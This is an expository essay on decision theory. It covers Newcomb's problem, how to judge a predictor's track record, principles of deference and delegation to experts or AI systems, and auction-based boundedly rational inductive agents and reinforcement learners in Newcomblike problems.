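Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, described a being that had never, as far as you know, been wrong about your choices, and had often correctly predicted the choices of other people, many of them similar to you. He did not say how many cases there were, but *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, suggests 67 earlier runs. If the predictor was right in all 67, its error rate is probably low, since a predictor that erred more than about 4.4 percent of the time would have had less than a 5 percent chance of getting them all right. But if only three of the 67 players one-boxed, a predictor that tossed a coin for those three would have had a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right.

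A bounded agent can guard against this by keeping four running totals: the number of players who made each choice and the number of correct forecasts for each. These totals show whether the record contains too few cases of a choice that matters to the decision. A short record can be enough to establish that a predictor is very good, but not that it is slightly better than chance. If $\alpha - \beta$ is really 0.002 and the forecasts are close to even, the agent needs about two million players making each choice before the sampling error is small enough to distinguish 0.002 from the threshold of 0.001.

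A long record may still consist of cases unlike the agent's own. Neal requires that, given the agent's choice, nothing the agent knows about itself should change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy. That includes private facts, such as having hated a decision theory course or feeling an initial pull towards one box. Real agents often know something about themselves that should change the estimate. For example, if earlier players each decided within a minute, the predictor's record with them may be a poor guide for an agent that will deliberate for a day.

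*Publications* (2013), an annotated list of the philosopher John Pollock's work, explains that knowing how often something happens among $Q$s and how often among $R$s does not determine how often it happens among things that are both. Suppose a predictor is right about 90 percent of philosophers and 60 percent of people who deliberate for a day. The laws of probability allow any accuracy for philosophers who deliberate for a day. Pollock argued that a reasoner may assume statistical independence by default and drop the assumption given contrary information. This suits an agent that can't investigate every connection. The agent can also count the record again using only players who resemble it in one or two respects that seem important, as long as enough players of both kinds remain. This takes one more pass through the data, though the agent has to guess which resemblances affect the prediction.

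Selective reporting can make a bad predictor look good in two ways. First, the agent may hear only about the luckiest predictor. If 1,024 people each guess ten even-odds choices, on average one of them gets all ten right. A long record protects against this, since a run of 67 lucky guesses would take about $10^{20}$ guessers. Second, somebody may delete the failures, and a long record doesn't protect against that. A predictor that tosses a coin needs only about 134 games to produce 67 successes, which are all the agent would see.

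To catch deletions, the agent needs a complete list of the games, drawn up in advance. It can then pick a random sample and ask for the results. If one game in ten ended in a failure or has no surviving result, a sample of 30 will include at least one such game about 96 percent of the time. Without such a list, the agent can count only the games it watched from the start. In Yudkowsky's version of the problem, the agent has itself watched a thousand games, so it can count those.

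None of these checks reveals what the predictor wants. A dishonest party may forecast perfectly and keep its word in small games so that people will trust it in a big one. Let $h$ be the agent's initial credence that the party is honest. If a patient cheat would behave just as well as an honest party while the stakes are low, a clean record at low stakes has probability 1 on either hypothesis, and

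$$\Pr(\text{honest} \mid \text{clean record}) = \frac{h \cdot 1}{h \cdot 1 + (1-h)\cdot 1} = h.$$

The agent can learn about honesty only from games in which a cheat would have cheated, so it has learned nothing about honesty from the games it has watched, however many there were.

The agent can roughly check the party's incentives. Suppose the party could have pocketed 10 dollars by cheating in each of 1,000 games and never did. If it is a cheat, it has given up 10,000 dollars to build its reputation, and it can recover that by cheating once for more than 10,000. The agent should therefore compare the present stake with the stakes in the record, and with the future business the party would lose if caught. It can also keep each stake below the value of that business. Another option is to hide which games are important, but a much stronger party may be able to work that out. The learning agents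 of Oesterheld and colleagues use an auction to limit how far they rely on untested advice.

In Newcomb's problem, a dishonest predictor could foresee one-boxing and still leave box B empty to save the million. The agent should therefore count full boxes, which also spares it from having to know what the forecasts were. Let $c$ be the probability that the predictor pays as promised when a million dollars is at stake. The EDT condition becomes

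$$c\,(\alpha - \beta) > 0.001.$$

With $\alpha - \beta = 0.90$, one-boxing is better if $c$ is above about 0.0011. One-boxing is worth the risk even if the predictor is probably a cheat, because trusting it costs at most 1,000 dollars. The same suspicion would rule out handing it one's savings, because one could lose everything for a modest possible gain.

### How the predictor predicts

Causal decision theorists object to treating the track record as a direct reason to one-box. In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, Pollock (2010) argued that the standard arguments for one box and for both boxes each raise a consideration that seems relevant but are incomplete, and that attempts to complete them rely on incorrect principles of rational decision making. Asking how the predictor makes its prediction yields a more complete argument, which he thought supports a form of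 causal decision theory. His version uses objective probabilities because he thought subjective probabilities make no sense for agents with realistic limits.

An example shows why the method matters. Suppose half the players are under 30, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for exactly those players. Suppose also that 70 percent of the under-30s one-box, while 30 percent of the rest do. The predictor then correctly forecasts 70 percent of one-boxers and 70 percent of two-boxers, so $\alpha - \beta = 0.4$. An EDT agent that knows only these figures, and does not connect them with its own age, expects 700,000 dollars from one-boxing and 301,000 from two-boxing.

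Suppose the agent now learns the rule. If it is 25, box B is full, and if it is 40, box B is empty. In either case its choice doesn't affect what is in the box, and it gets 1,000 dollars more by taking both. Once the agent knows its age and the rule, its choice carries no further information about the forecast, so EDT also recommends two-boxing. The predictor's record is still accurate, but it is no longer a reason to one-box, even for an agent that follows EDT. Neal's requirement about private knowledge excludes such cases from Newcomb's problem, but an agent that knows only the record can't be sure it isn't in such a case.

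Neal extends Pollock's question by describing predictors that could exist. A predictor that uses ordinary statistical patterns in people's histories could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box without being nearly perfect. Neal argues that players facing such a predictor should take both boxes, for the usual causal reasons. He also argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating people's thoughts. If an accurate simulation of a person is conscious, as functionalism about consciousness implies, the player might be the simulation, as in Aaronson's argument, and CDT recommends one-boxing. If the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, Neal finds that a player may do best by choosing at random.

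The credence needed for this is small. Let $s$ be a CDT agent's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose it cares only about how much the real participant receives. One-boxing causes a gain of 1,000,000 dollars if the agent is the simulation and a loss of 1,000 if it is not. It is the better act when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,s > 1{,}000\,(1-s),$$

or when $s$ exceeds about 0.001. A track record therefore has a use in CDT too, as evidence about the method. If only simulation could produce a nearly flawless record, such a record should raise $s$. That inference is much weaker for an artificial agent than for the human participants in Neal's definition, because a predictor can sometimes prove what a program will do without running it.

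Evidentialists can reply that EDT already gives the method its proper weight. Information about the method matters to an EDT agent when it changes $\alpha$ or $\beta$, as it did for the player who learned the age rule. An agent facing a much stronger predictor often can't discover the method, and until it does, the record is its best evidence about what it will find in the box. Price and Liu question the causal side's starting point by asking whether it is rational to do $A$ in order to achieve $B$ because $A$ causes $B$, or whether the rationality of doing so is part of what makes it true that $A$ causes $B$. If the rationality comes first, a causalist can't settle what to do in Newcomb's problem by pointing out that the choice doesn't cause the money to be there, since whether it does would depend on what it is rational to do.

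Causalists can reply that a CDT agent does not have to identify the predictor's method. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more under any method that leaves the agent sure it is not the simulation, so the agent only has to judge whether simulation is likely enough to matter. The two sides still disagree about an accurate predictor that does not simulate the agent and keeps its method secret. An EDT agent that has seen the predictor's good track record one-boxes, a CDT agent two-boxes, and more data on its successes would not change either choice.

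### When to let an expert decide

A stronger party can also advise the agent or decide for it. The agent then needs to know when that party's choices are likely to be better than its own. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) treats deference as a willingness to grant power of attorney. The agent defers to an expert if, for every decision, it would rather have the choice made using the expert's probabilities than its own.

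In their model there is a finite set of possible worlds. The agent has a probability distribution $\pi$ over them, and $P_w$ is the expert's distribution if $w$ is the actual world. An option $O$ has a utility in each world. A strategy $S$ follows the expert if, in each world, it picks an option that is best by the expert's probabilities there. The agent values the expert if, for every set of options and every $O$ in it,

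$$\mathbb{E}_\pi(S) \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi(O).$$

Suppose there are two worlds, $a$ and $b$, and the agent thinks them equally likely. A bet on the actual world wins 1 and a bet on the other world loses 1. If the expert gives $a$ a probability of 0.9 when $a$ is actual, and gives $b$ a probability of 0.8 when $b$ is actual, it always picks the winning bet. The agent expects 1 from following it and 0 from choosing alone. If the expert instead gives the actual world a probability of only 0.2, it always picks the losing bet, and the agent expects −1 from following it. This second expert's average probability for $a$ is one half, the same as the agent's, so an agent that looked only at averages would miss that the expert is always wrong. An overall success rate can similarly hide the fact that a predictor never discriminates between cases.

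Earlier theories of deference relied on a principle called Reflection. It tells the agent to adopt the expert's probabilities on learning what they are:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho.$$

This can't work for a modest expert, meaning one that is unsure whether its own opinions are the expert ones. On learning that $\rho$ is the expert's distribution, the agent becomes certain of that fact, but a modest expert with distribution $\rho$ is not certain of it. A popular repair, New Reflection, has the agent adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned the same fact:

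$$\pi(\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho(\cdot \mid P = \rho).$$

Dorst and colleagues show that New Reflection is too weak a repair. In the example of the expert that always picks the losing bet, learning which distribution the expert has reveals which world is actual. The agent and the expert would then agree completely, so New Reflection holds even though the agent would be foolish to let the expert bet for it.

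Their own principle, Total Trust, falls between the two. It concerns any quantity $X$ whose value depends on the world, such as the profit from a plan, and any threshold $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big(X \mid \mathbb{E}_P(X) \ge t\big) \ge t.$$

An agent totally trusts an expert if, on learning that the expert's estimate of any quantity $X$ is at least $t$, the agent's own estimate would also be at least $t$. Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent values an expert if and only if it totally trusts the expert. Both conditions are equivalent to the agent expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

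An expert can have an excellent record on yes-or-no questions and still fail the standard when payoffs vary in size. In one of their examples, an agent assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three worlds. It trusts the expert's probability for every proposition, including conditional probabilities. A gamble pays 29 in the first world and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. Its expected value is positive under each of the three distributions the expert might have, but −0.26 under the agent's own probabilities, so the agent would rather decline than let the expert accept.

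No finite track record can verify Total Trust, because the condition covers every quantity and every threshold. The theory describes what an agent must believe about an expert before handing over all its decisions, but not how a bounded agent could come to believe it. The expert can also be the agent's own later self, so the theory is relevant to whether the agent should fix a policy early.

Like Halpern and Pass's framework, the theory assumes that the probabilities of the worlds stay the same whichever option the agent takes. If the worlds specify only whether box B is full, an expert would therefore recommend two-boxing whatever its probabilities were. Total Trust can justify following advice about tomorrow's weather or a digit of pi, but it can't make the predictor's record of correct forecasts a reason to one-box, because the evidential argument depends on the link between act and forecast,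 which the model leaves out.

### Trust on every problem and on one

People rarely trust an expert about everything. *Local Trust*, an online essay on this theory of deference, gives the example of a weather service. People should use its rain forecasts, but they should probably ignore its forecasts of a company's share price in ten years. Dorst and colleagues define this local deference by considering only decisions whose outcomes depend on the answer to a given question, such as what tomorrow's weather will be.

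*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to when people should delegate decisions to AI systems. Universal delegation means being willing to hand over any decision problem. Context-specific delegation means handing over a particular kind of problem, or delegating because the results will be better on average. The paper separates three properties of a delegate: the accuracy of its beliefs, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the range of problems and acts available to it.

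One example involves a bet on rain. The agent's credence in rain is 0.5, and the forecaster's is either 0.6 or 0.4. The agent believes the forecaster is so underconfident that it certainly rains when the forecaster says 0.6 and certainly doesn't when the forecaster says 0.4. Someone will offer the agent a bet that costs $x$ and pays 1 if it rains, and the agent can let the forecaster decide whether to accept. At $x = 0.5$, the agent expects a profit of 0 if it decides alone. It expects 0.25 if it delegates, because it believes the forecaster will accept only when it is going to rain. At any other price, the agent expects delegating to be at least as good as deciding alone.

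The agent should therefore delegate every bet of this kind, although it disagrees with the forecaster's probabilities. An agent that can hear the forecast before choosing, however, does better by correcting it from the record than by delegating. At $x = 0.9$, for example, the forecaster always declines, while an agent that heard the forecast of 0.6 first would accept and win 0.1. The correction needs only a short table of how often it rained after each forecast, so even a very limited agent can make it.

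Universal delegation is much harder to justify. If the delegate shares the agent's utilities, it requires Total Trust. If the utilities may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter condition for a delegate that is certain of its own beliefs and values, given some assumptions about the available acts. Whenever the agent would prefer act $a$ to act $b$ after learning exactly what the delegate believes and wants, the delegate must also prefer $a$ to $b$. A single disagreement violates the condition, because the agent might face a choice between just those two acts.

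Another example shows how different aims can cancel out an advantage in accuracy. A box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice may open it and receive that amount or leave it closed and receive nothing. Opening is worth 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. Bob sees one of the two values that are not in the box. If he shared Alice's aims, he would open the box unless he saw the 8, and she would receive 14/6, or about 2.33, on average. But Bob values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. Alice then receives an average of 23/12, or about 1.92, over the twelve equally likely cases in the paper. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she does better to choose for herself, even though Bob knows more than she does. Alice would need a record of the payoffs Bob had won for her to see the combined effect of his knowledge and his aims,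 because a record of his beliefs would show only his advantage in knowledge.

Reach can have the opposite effect. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can access only three boxes, while Bob can access those three and two better ones. If each is equally likely to face any box within reach, Alice averages about 0.67 by choosing well and Bob averages 1.9. She should delegate to him even if there is a small conflict of interest because he charges her a fee of 1. Herrmann and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the delegate's worst option is better for Alice than her own best. She then does better by delegating even if the delegate is trying to harm her. But a delegate's greater reach may also expose her to far worse problems than she would have faced by herself, and then she may do better not to delegate, even to someone whose beliefs and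 values she fully trusts.

To compare delegates, the agent needs probabilities for which problems each one would face and how each would handle them. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn by trial and error whether delegating leads to better outcomes. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm moved towards the best policy over repeated rounds. They warn that this learning becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because an agent may not survive its early mistakes or may face the decision only once.

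## Learning by testing which advice delivers what it promises

In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of boundedly rational inductive agents, an agent faces an endless series of decisions and learns by trial and error which programs on a list to follow. Each program recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent judges a trial by whether it received the promised reward, and it keeps following only the programs that deliver what they promise. It never has to check how a program arrived at its advice, so the advice can rest on computation that the agent could not do itself.

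### Why advice needs a promise

In each round $t$ the agent sees a finite set of options, chooses one and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that there is any fact about this.

The simplest way to learn from rewards is what psychologists call the law of effect, by which animals tend to repeat actions that were followed by satisfaction. An agent could apply this to policies by following whichever has earned the most per round so far. But a policy's average depends on the rounds in which the agent tried it. Suppose each option is a number, and the agent's reward is the number it picks. Half the rounds are poor, with options 0.1 and 0.4, and half are rich, with options 0.6 and 0.9. One policy always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above one half, or the larger number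 if neither is above one half. If the agent tries the first policy only in poor rounds and the second only in rich ones, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6. The agent then settles on the second and gives up 0.3 in every rich round.

Choosing at random which policy to test would remove this bias, as it does in a medical trial. However, Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a theory of rational choice to require randomness that the agent's environment can't predict. Without such randomness, every fixed testing schedule is biased on some series of decisions. A schedule that alternates between two policies, for example, fails if rewards differ between odd and even rounds.

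Promises solve the problem because they can vary from round to round. For example, the promise for taking the larger number can be 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones. The agent compares each reward with the promise for that round, so it doesn't matter that it tested different policies in different conditions.

### The criterion

Oesterheld and colleagues call each advising program a hypothesis. Write $h_t$ for the reward that hypothesis $h$ promises in round $t$. The agent also states an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get from its own choice. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run:

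$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0.$$

This no-overestimation condition is weak by itself, since an agent that always estimates 0 meets it whatever it chooses. The rest of the criterion concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's estimate. The agent *rejects* $h$ in every round where $h_t > e_t$, and it must have grounds for doing so. A *test set* $M$ for $h$ is a set of rounds in which the agent chose what $h$ recommended. The *record* of $h$ on its test set adds up how far the rewards exceeded or fell short of the promises:

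$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t).$$

The agent *covers* $h$ if it rejects $h$ only finitely many times, or if the record of $h$, taken at the rounds where the agent rejects it, falls towards minus infinity. A boundedly rational inductive agent never overestimates in the long run and covers every hypothesis on its list.

The two conditions limit the agent's estimates from both sides. An agent that estimates too low will reject hypotheses that deliver what they promise, with no record of failure to justify it, while one that estimates too high will get less reward than it expects. The agent doesn't have to test every hypothesis, though. When the options give rewards of 1/3 and 2/3, it can ignore a hypothesis that recommends the 1/3 option and accurately promises 1/3, because a sensible agent expects at least that much.

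Bets on pi show how this constrains choice. In each round the agent may take a sure amount $x_t$, which varies, or the value of a new remote binary digit of pi. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly $x_t$. Its record can never fall below zero, so from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$. If the agent cannot predict the digits, this hypothesis beats its promise by $\varepsilon$ per test on average, and the agent may reject it only finitely often. The same holds for every smaller $\varepsilon$. In the limit, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of $x_t$ and one half, and the agent must actually earn that much on average. An agent that cannot predict the digits can do this only by taking the digit when $x_t$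 is below one half and the sure amount when it is above, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

### The auction

To show that a bounded agent can meet the criterion, Oesterheld and colleagues build one around an auction. Every hypothesis has an account, which starts at zero. The account balance is its wealth. In each round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less.
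2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

A hypothesis with wealth 2 that bids 0.8 and earns 0.5 drops to 1.7 before the allowance. If it keeps promising more than it earns, its wealth runs out and it can no longer win with large promises.

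The allowance lets poor or untested hypotheses try again. It has to meet two requirements: each hypothesis must receive an infinite total over time, while the amount paid to all hypotheses together must average out to zero per round. One suitable rule gives hypothesis number $i$ on the list

$$A(n,i) = \frac{1}{n\,i^2}$$

in round $n$. The total for hypothesis $i$ grows like $(\ln n)/i^2$, which has no upper limit. The amount paid to all hypotheses in round $n$ is about $1.64/n$, which shrinks to nothing.

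The agent can't overestimate for long, because wealth that is once non-negative stays non-negative. Whatever the winners overpaid must have come from allowances, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \;\le\; \text{all allowances paid up to round } T.$$

Over a million rounds, the right-hand side is only about 24, whatever the rewards are. Coverage follows from the cap on bids. The agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis promised more than the winning bid, so it must have had too little money to bid what it promised. Its allowances add up without limit, so if the agent keeps rejecting it, it must have lost that money in auctions it won, which are its tests.

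By Theorem 1, this construction works for any series of decisions and any rewards, if some program can list the hypotheses and each hypothesis runs in time of order $g(t)$ in round $t$, where $g$ grows at least as fast as a logarithm. The agent itself needs time of order $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ must grow without limit but can do so very slowly. To keep the work finite, the agent gives allowances in round $n$ only to hypotheses numbered below $n$ and ignores the rest until later.

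Theorem 2 shows, by the same diagonal argument as before, that the agent needs this extra time. Suppose the agent covers every hypothesis that runs in time of order $g(t)$, and that infinitely often it has at least two options and estimates less than 1. If the agent also ran in time of order $g(t)$, one of these hypotheses could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent doesn't pick, and promise 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often and never test it, so it would not cover the hypothesis, contrary to our assumption.

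An agent therefore needs slightly more computation than any hypothesis it covers, so it cannot include a far stronger predictor's program among its hypotheses. But it can include a short program that reads the predictor's announcements and acts on them.

### Two problems with a predictor

Theorem 3 applies when, in every round, the agent can quickly identify an option that pays at least $L_t$ whenever the agent takes it, and can quickly compute $L_t$. If the agent covers all hypotheses that run within the time limit, its long-run average reward is at least the average of $L_t$. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises $L_t$. The agent receives at least $L_t$ whenever it follows this recommendation, so it can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimates are at least $L_t$, and its rewards must match those estimates on average.

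In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, option $a_0$ pays 1/2 and option $a_1$ pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. Theorem 3 applies with $L_t = 1/2$, so the agent takes $a_0$ in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Consider an auction with only two bidders, in which hypothesis 1 recommends $a_0$ and promises 1/2, and hypothesis 2 recommends $a_1$ and promises 1. With the allowance $1/(n\,i^2)$, hypothesis 2 saves just over 1/2, wins a round, receives nothing and starts saving again. Its first four wins come after about 4, 33, 250 and 1,800 rounds, and each wait is about 7.4 times as long as the last. The agent never stops testing $a_1$, but its average loss per round from these tests soon becomes almost zero.

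In Newcomb's problem, dividing all the payoffs by 1,001,000 dollars puts them between 0 and 1. If the predictor is always right, one-boxing then pays about 0.999 and two-boxing about 0.001. By Theorem 3, the agent must average at least 0.999, which it can do only by one-boxing almost always. The theorem requires the payoff to be guaranteed only in rounds when the agent one-boxes, so a causal theorist can accept it and still say that the agent gives up 1,000 dollars in each of those rounds.

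By trying both choices itself, the agent also learns whether the forecast varies with its own choice, which it could not learn from a predictor's track record with other people. The predictor that forecast one-boxing for everyone under 30 had a good record, but a 25-year-old who knew its rule had no evidential reason to one-box. Suppose a boundedly rational inductive agent plays repeatedly as a 25-year-old and doesn't know the rule. Box B is full whatever the agent does, so a hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and promises 1,001,000 dollars will deliver that amount every time, and the agent learns to take both.

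### An adviser on the digits of pi

When a predictor or adviser sometimes errs, no option has a guaranteed payoff. Theorem 4 covers options whose payoffs look random to the agent. Suppose an option has a mean payoff $\mu_t$ in round $t$ that the agent can quickly compute. The payoffs count as random if no method that runs within the agent's time limit can select in advance an infinite set of rounds in which the average payoff differs from the average of $\mu_t$. In the long run the agent then earns at least $\mu_t$ on average. The payoffs can even come from the digits of pi, provided the agent can't predict them. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that errs irregularly in 5 percent of rounds, one-boxing pays 950,000 dollars on average, and the agent can earn at least that much only by one-boxing in almost every round. The theorem therefore implies that it will do so.

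The options may also come with information. Oesterheld and colleagues mention an option whose description happens to state the trillionth digit of pi. Suppose, then, that a party with far more computing power announces a remote binary digit of pi before each choice and is right 90 percent of the time. One option pays the digit and the other pays 0.6. Without the adviser, the agent can do no better than take the 0.6 every time. With the adviser, it can take the digit after hearing "1" and the 0.6 after hearing "0". Ones and zeros are equally common, so the adviser announces each half the time, and the agent earns on average

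$$\tfrac12 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6 = 0.75.$$

Following the adviser gives the agent an option with mean 0.9 or 0.6 in each round, depending on the announcement. If the agent can't tell in advance when the adviser will be wrong, Theorem 4 guarantees it at least 0.75 on average. The agent benefits from a calculation it could neither do nor check, using a hypothesis that only has to read one digit.

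Four hypotheses show how the auction finds good advice:

| Hypothesis | Promise after "1" | Promise after "0" | Average gain when it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Follow the adviser, promise by announcement | 0.89 | 0.6 | 0.01 after "1", 0 after "0" |
| Follow the adviser, same promise every time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 after "1", −0.15 after "0" |
| Always take the digit | 1 | 1 | −0.1 after "1", −0.9 after "0" |

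The gains are calculated as if each hypothesis could afford its full bid, but "Always take the digit" soon goes broke. The hypothesis with the flat promise of 0.75 also loses its money, even though it follows the best policy and its promise matches that policy's average reward. After "1", the second hypothesis outbids it, so it misses the rounds that would have made it a profit. After "0", it wins, pays 0.75 and gets 0.6. Promises have to be accurate for each kind of round, not just overall, because a hypothesis wins only the rounds in which it promises more than its rivals.

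With an adviser of accuracy $a$, following the advice earns $a/2 + 0.3$ on average, which beats the sure 0.6 if $a$ is above 0.6. If $a$ is below 0.4, the agent does better by taking the digit after hearing "0". The agent can earn 0.8 on average with an adviser that is always wrong, the same as with one that is always right. The hypothesis "do the opposite" is no harder to run than "do as the adviser says", and the agent will learn to use it without understanding why the adviser errs.

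A hostile adviser is harder to handle, because it can be accurate until the agent relies on it. Suppose the adviser is right 90 percent of the time for a million rounds, and no rival outbids the hypothesis that promises 0.89 after "1". That hypothesis wins about 500,000 of those rounds at an average gain of 0.01, so it accumulates about 5,000 in wealth. If the adviser then announces "1" only when the digit is 0, the hypothesis loses 0.89 each time. It can keep bidding for about 5,600 such rounds, and the agent gets nothing in any of them.

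Even so, the adviser can't hold the agent's long-run average below 0.6. The sure option yields 0.6 whatever anyone announces, so Theorem 3 applies. The auction also gives a bound for a finite number of rounds. If "always take the 0.6" is second on the list, it can bid in full after six rounds, and from then on the winning bid is never below 0.6. The agent's total reward over a million rounds is at least the sum of the winning bids minus about 24, so it is at most 30 below 600,000. In the example, the agent's earlier gains from the adviser cover its losses from the betrayal.

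### Learners that end up taking both boxes

Other learning methods can reach the opposite answer in Newcomb's problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. A value-based learner estimates each action's value, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries the others. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such learners do when rewards depend on both the action taken and the learner's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each possible action.

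The motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. If other drivers don't know which to expect, careful days may look better. Once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know they are timid, people cut in front of them more often, so driving carefully has a different value than it did when nobody expected it.

A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it might take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners that eventually choose only the actions with the highest estimated reward, and whose estimates become accurate whenever their policy settles. They prove that such a learner can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. If it settled on any other policy, some action would have a higher expected reward than one it was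 taking. Its estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would change its policy.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the learner's probability $p$ of one-boxing, and the other box holds 5. Two-boxing therefore pays 5 more on average under any policy. A learner that one-boxes 90 percent of the time averages 9 when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both, so it shifts towards two-boxing. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often and both averages fall, but two-boxing still pays more. The learner's expected reward is $5 + 5p$, which is highest when it always one-boxes, but the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box. If the learner settles on a policy under these conditions, it ends up with 5 instead of 10.

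If the learner stops exploring, it may settle on a policy that is only *weakly ratifiable*, which means that the actions it takes all have the same value. Any policy that always takes one action meets this condition. So a learner can settle on one-boxing if it stops trying two-boxing early enough, but only because it no longer collects the evidence that would change its policy. In other problems, even a learner that stops exploring can't settle on the best policy. Bell and colleagues describe one in which the best policy takes one action with probability 101/200, but that action always pays 1 more than the other, so the policy is not even weakly ratifiable.

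The results for Newcomb's problem conflict largely because the predictors forecast different things. In the usual version, the predictor forecasts the act with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem if the agent can't randomise unpredictably. A value-based learner that explores enough would then learn that one-boxing pays more and choose it. In their own version, the predictor knows only the probability of each act, so a learner that occasionally tries two-boxing collects from a box that was filled because it usually one-boxes. The one-boxing result for boundedly rational inductive agents, like the result for the usual version, depends on the predictor foreseeing each choice, including those made to test advice. A predictor that can run the agent's auction will foresee them.

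Learning theorists often use a different standard, regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best alternative would have paid in the same circumstances. Oesterheld and colleagues object to it with another version of Newcomb's problem. If an agent one-boxes with probability $p$, one-boxing pays $1/4 + p/2$ and two-boxing pays $p/4$ more. An agent that always one-boxes earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because two-boxing would have paid 1. An agent that always two-boxes has no regret but earns only 1/4, the least possible for any $p$.

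Strong ratifiability doesn't always conflict with doing well. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, then goes to the predicted city to meet it. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death knows only the agent's probabilities, so choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only strongly ratifiable one. They also prove that every problem of this kind has a strongly ratifiable policy if rewards and any later situations vary smoothly with the agent's probabilities.

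A learner may still fail to reach a ratifiable policy. One that always gives nearly all its probability to a single action can't settle in Death in Damascus, because it never divides its probability evenly. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, gives more to those with higher estimates, and explores less over time. In simulations of a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, the best policy is to flee two times in three, and this learner reliably approached it as long as exploration declined slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem with only one strongly ratifiable policy, and this kind of learner almost surely drifts away from that policy whenever it gets close.

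### How long the long run is

The theorems guarantee only long-run averages, so they leave open how soon an agent benefits from a good hypothesis. In the auction, that depends on the hypothesis's position on the list. Suppose a reliable rival always bids 0.6, so a newcomer needs more than 0.6 to win its first test. With the allowance $1/(n\,i^2)$, hypothesis 2 has saved enough after 6 rounds, hypothesis 3 after 124, and hypothesis 10 only after more than $10^{25}$. If "follow the adviser" is tenth on the list, the agent gets no practical benefit from having an adviser.

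A larger allowance shortens the wait. If hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$ in round $n$, which also meets both requirements, hypothesis 10 can win its first test after about 950 rounds. But the agent then also tests more bad advice, and after 1,000 rounds the bound on its average overestimation is about 0.10 instead of 0.012. The designer must order the list and set the allowances before knowing which hypotheses are good, much as a Bayesian must choose a prior. The theorems hold whatever the designer chooses.

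A criterion based on long-run averages also allows rare disasters. Suppose an adviser misleads the agent only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The agent can lose all of those rounds and still meet the criterion, because they make up a vanishing share of all rounds. These losses matter only when some rounds have higher stakes than others. Rewards have to fit between 0 and 1, so if one of those rounds is worth a million dollars and every other round is worth a dollar, the ordinary rewards shrink to a millionth and the single large loss outweighs hundreds of thousands of small gains.

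### One round at a time

A boundedly rational inductive agent tries to maximise its reward in the current round and ignores how its choice affects later rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately, but it matters when a predictor learns from the agent's past behaviour.

Suppose box B holds $10f$, where $f$ is the fraction of past rounds in which the agent one-boxed. The other box holds 5, and the offer states the current value of $f$. In each round, two-boxing yields exactly 5 more than one-boxing. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises $10f + 5$, scaled to the allowed range, always delivers what it promises. Theorem 3, which leads the agent to one-box when the predictor foresees each choice, therefore implies that here the agent must come to two-box almost always. Then $f$ falls towards zero, and the agent ends up with about 5 per round, when always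 one-boxing would have earned it about 10.

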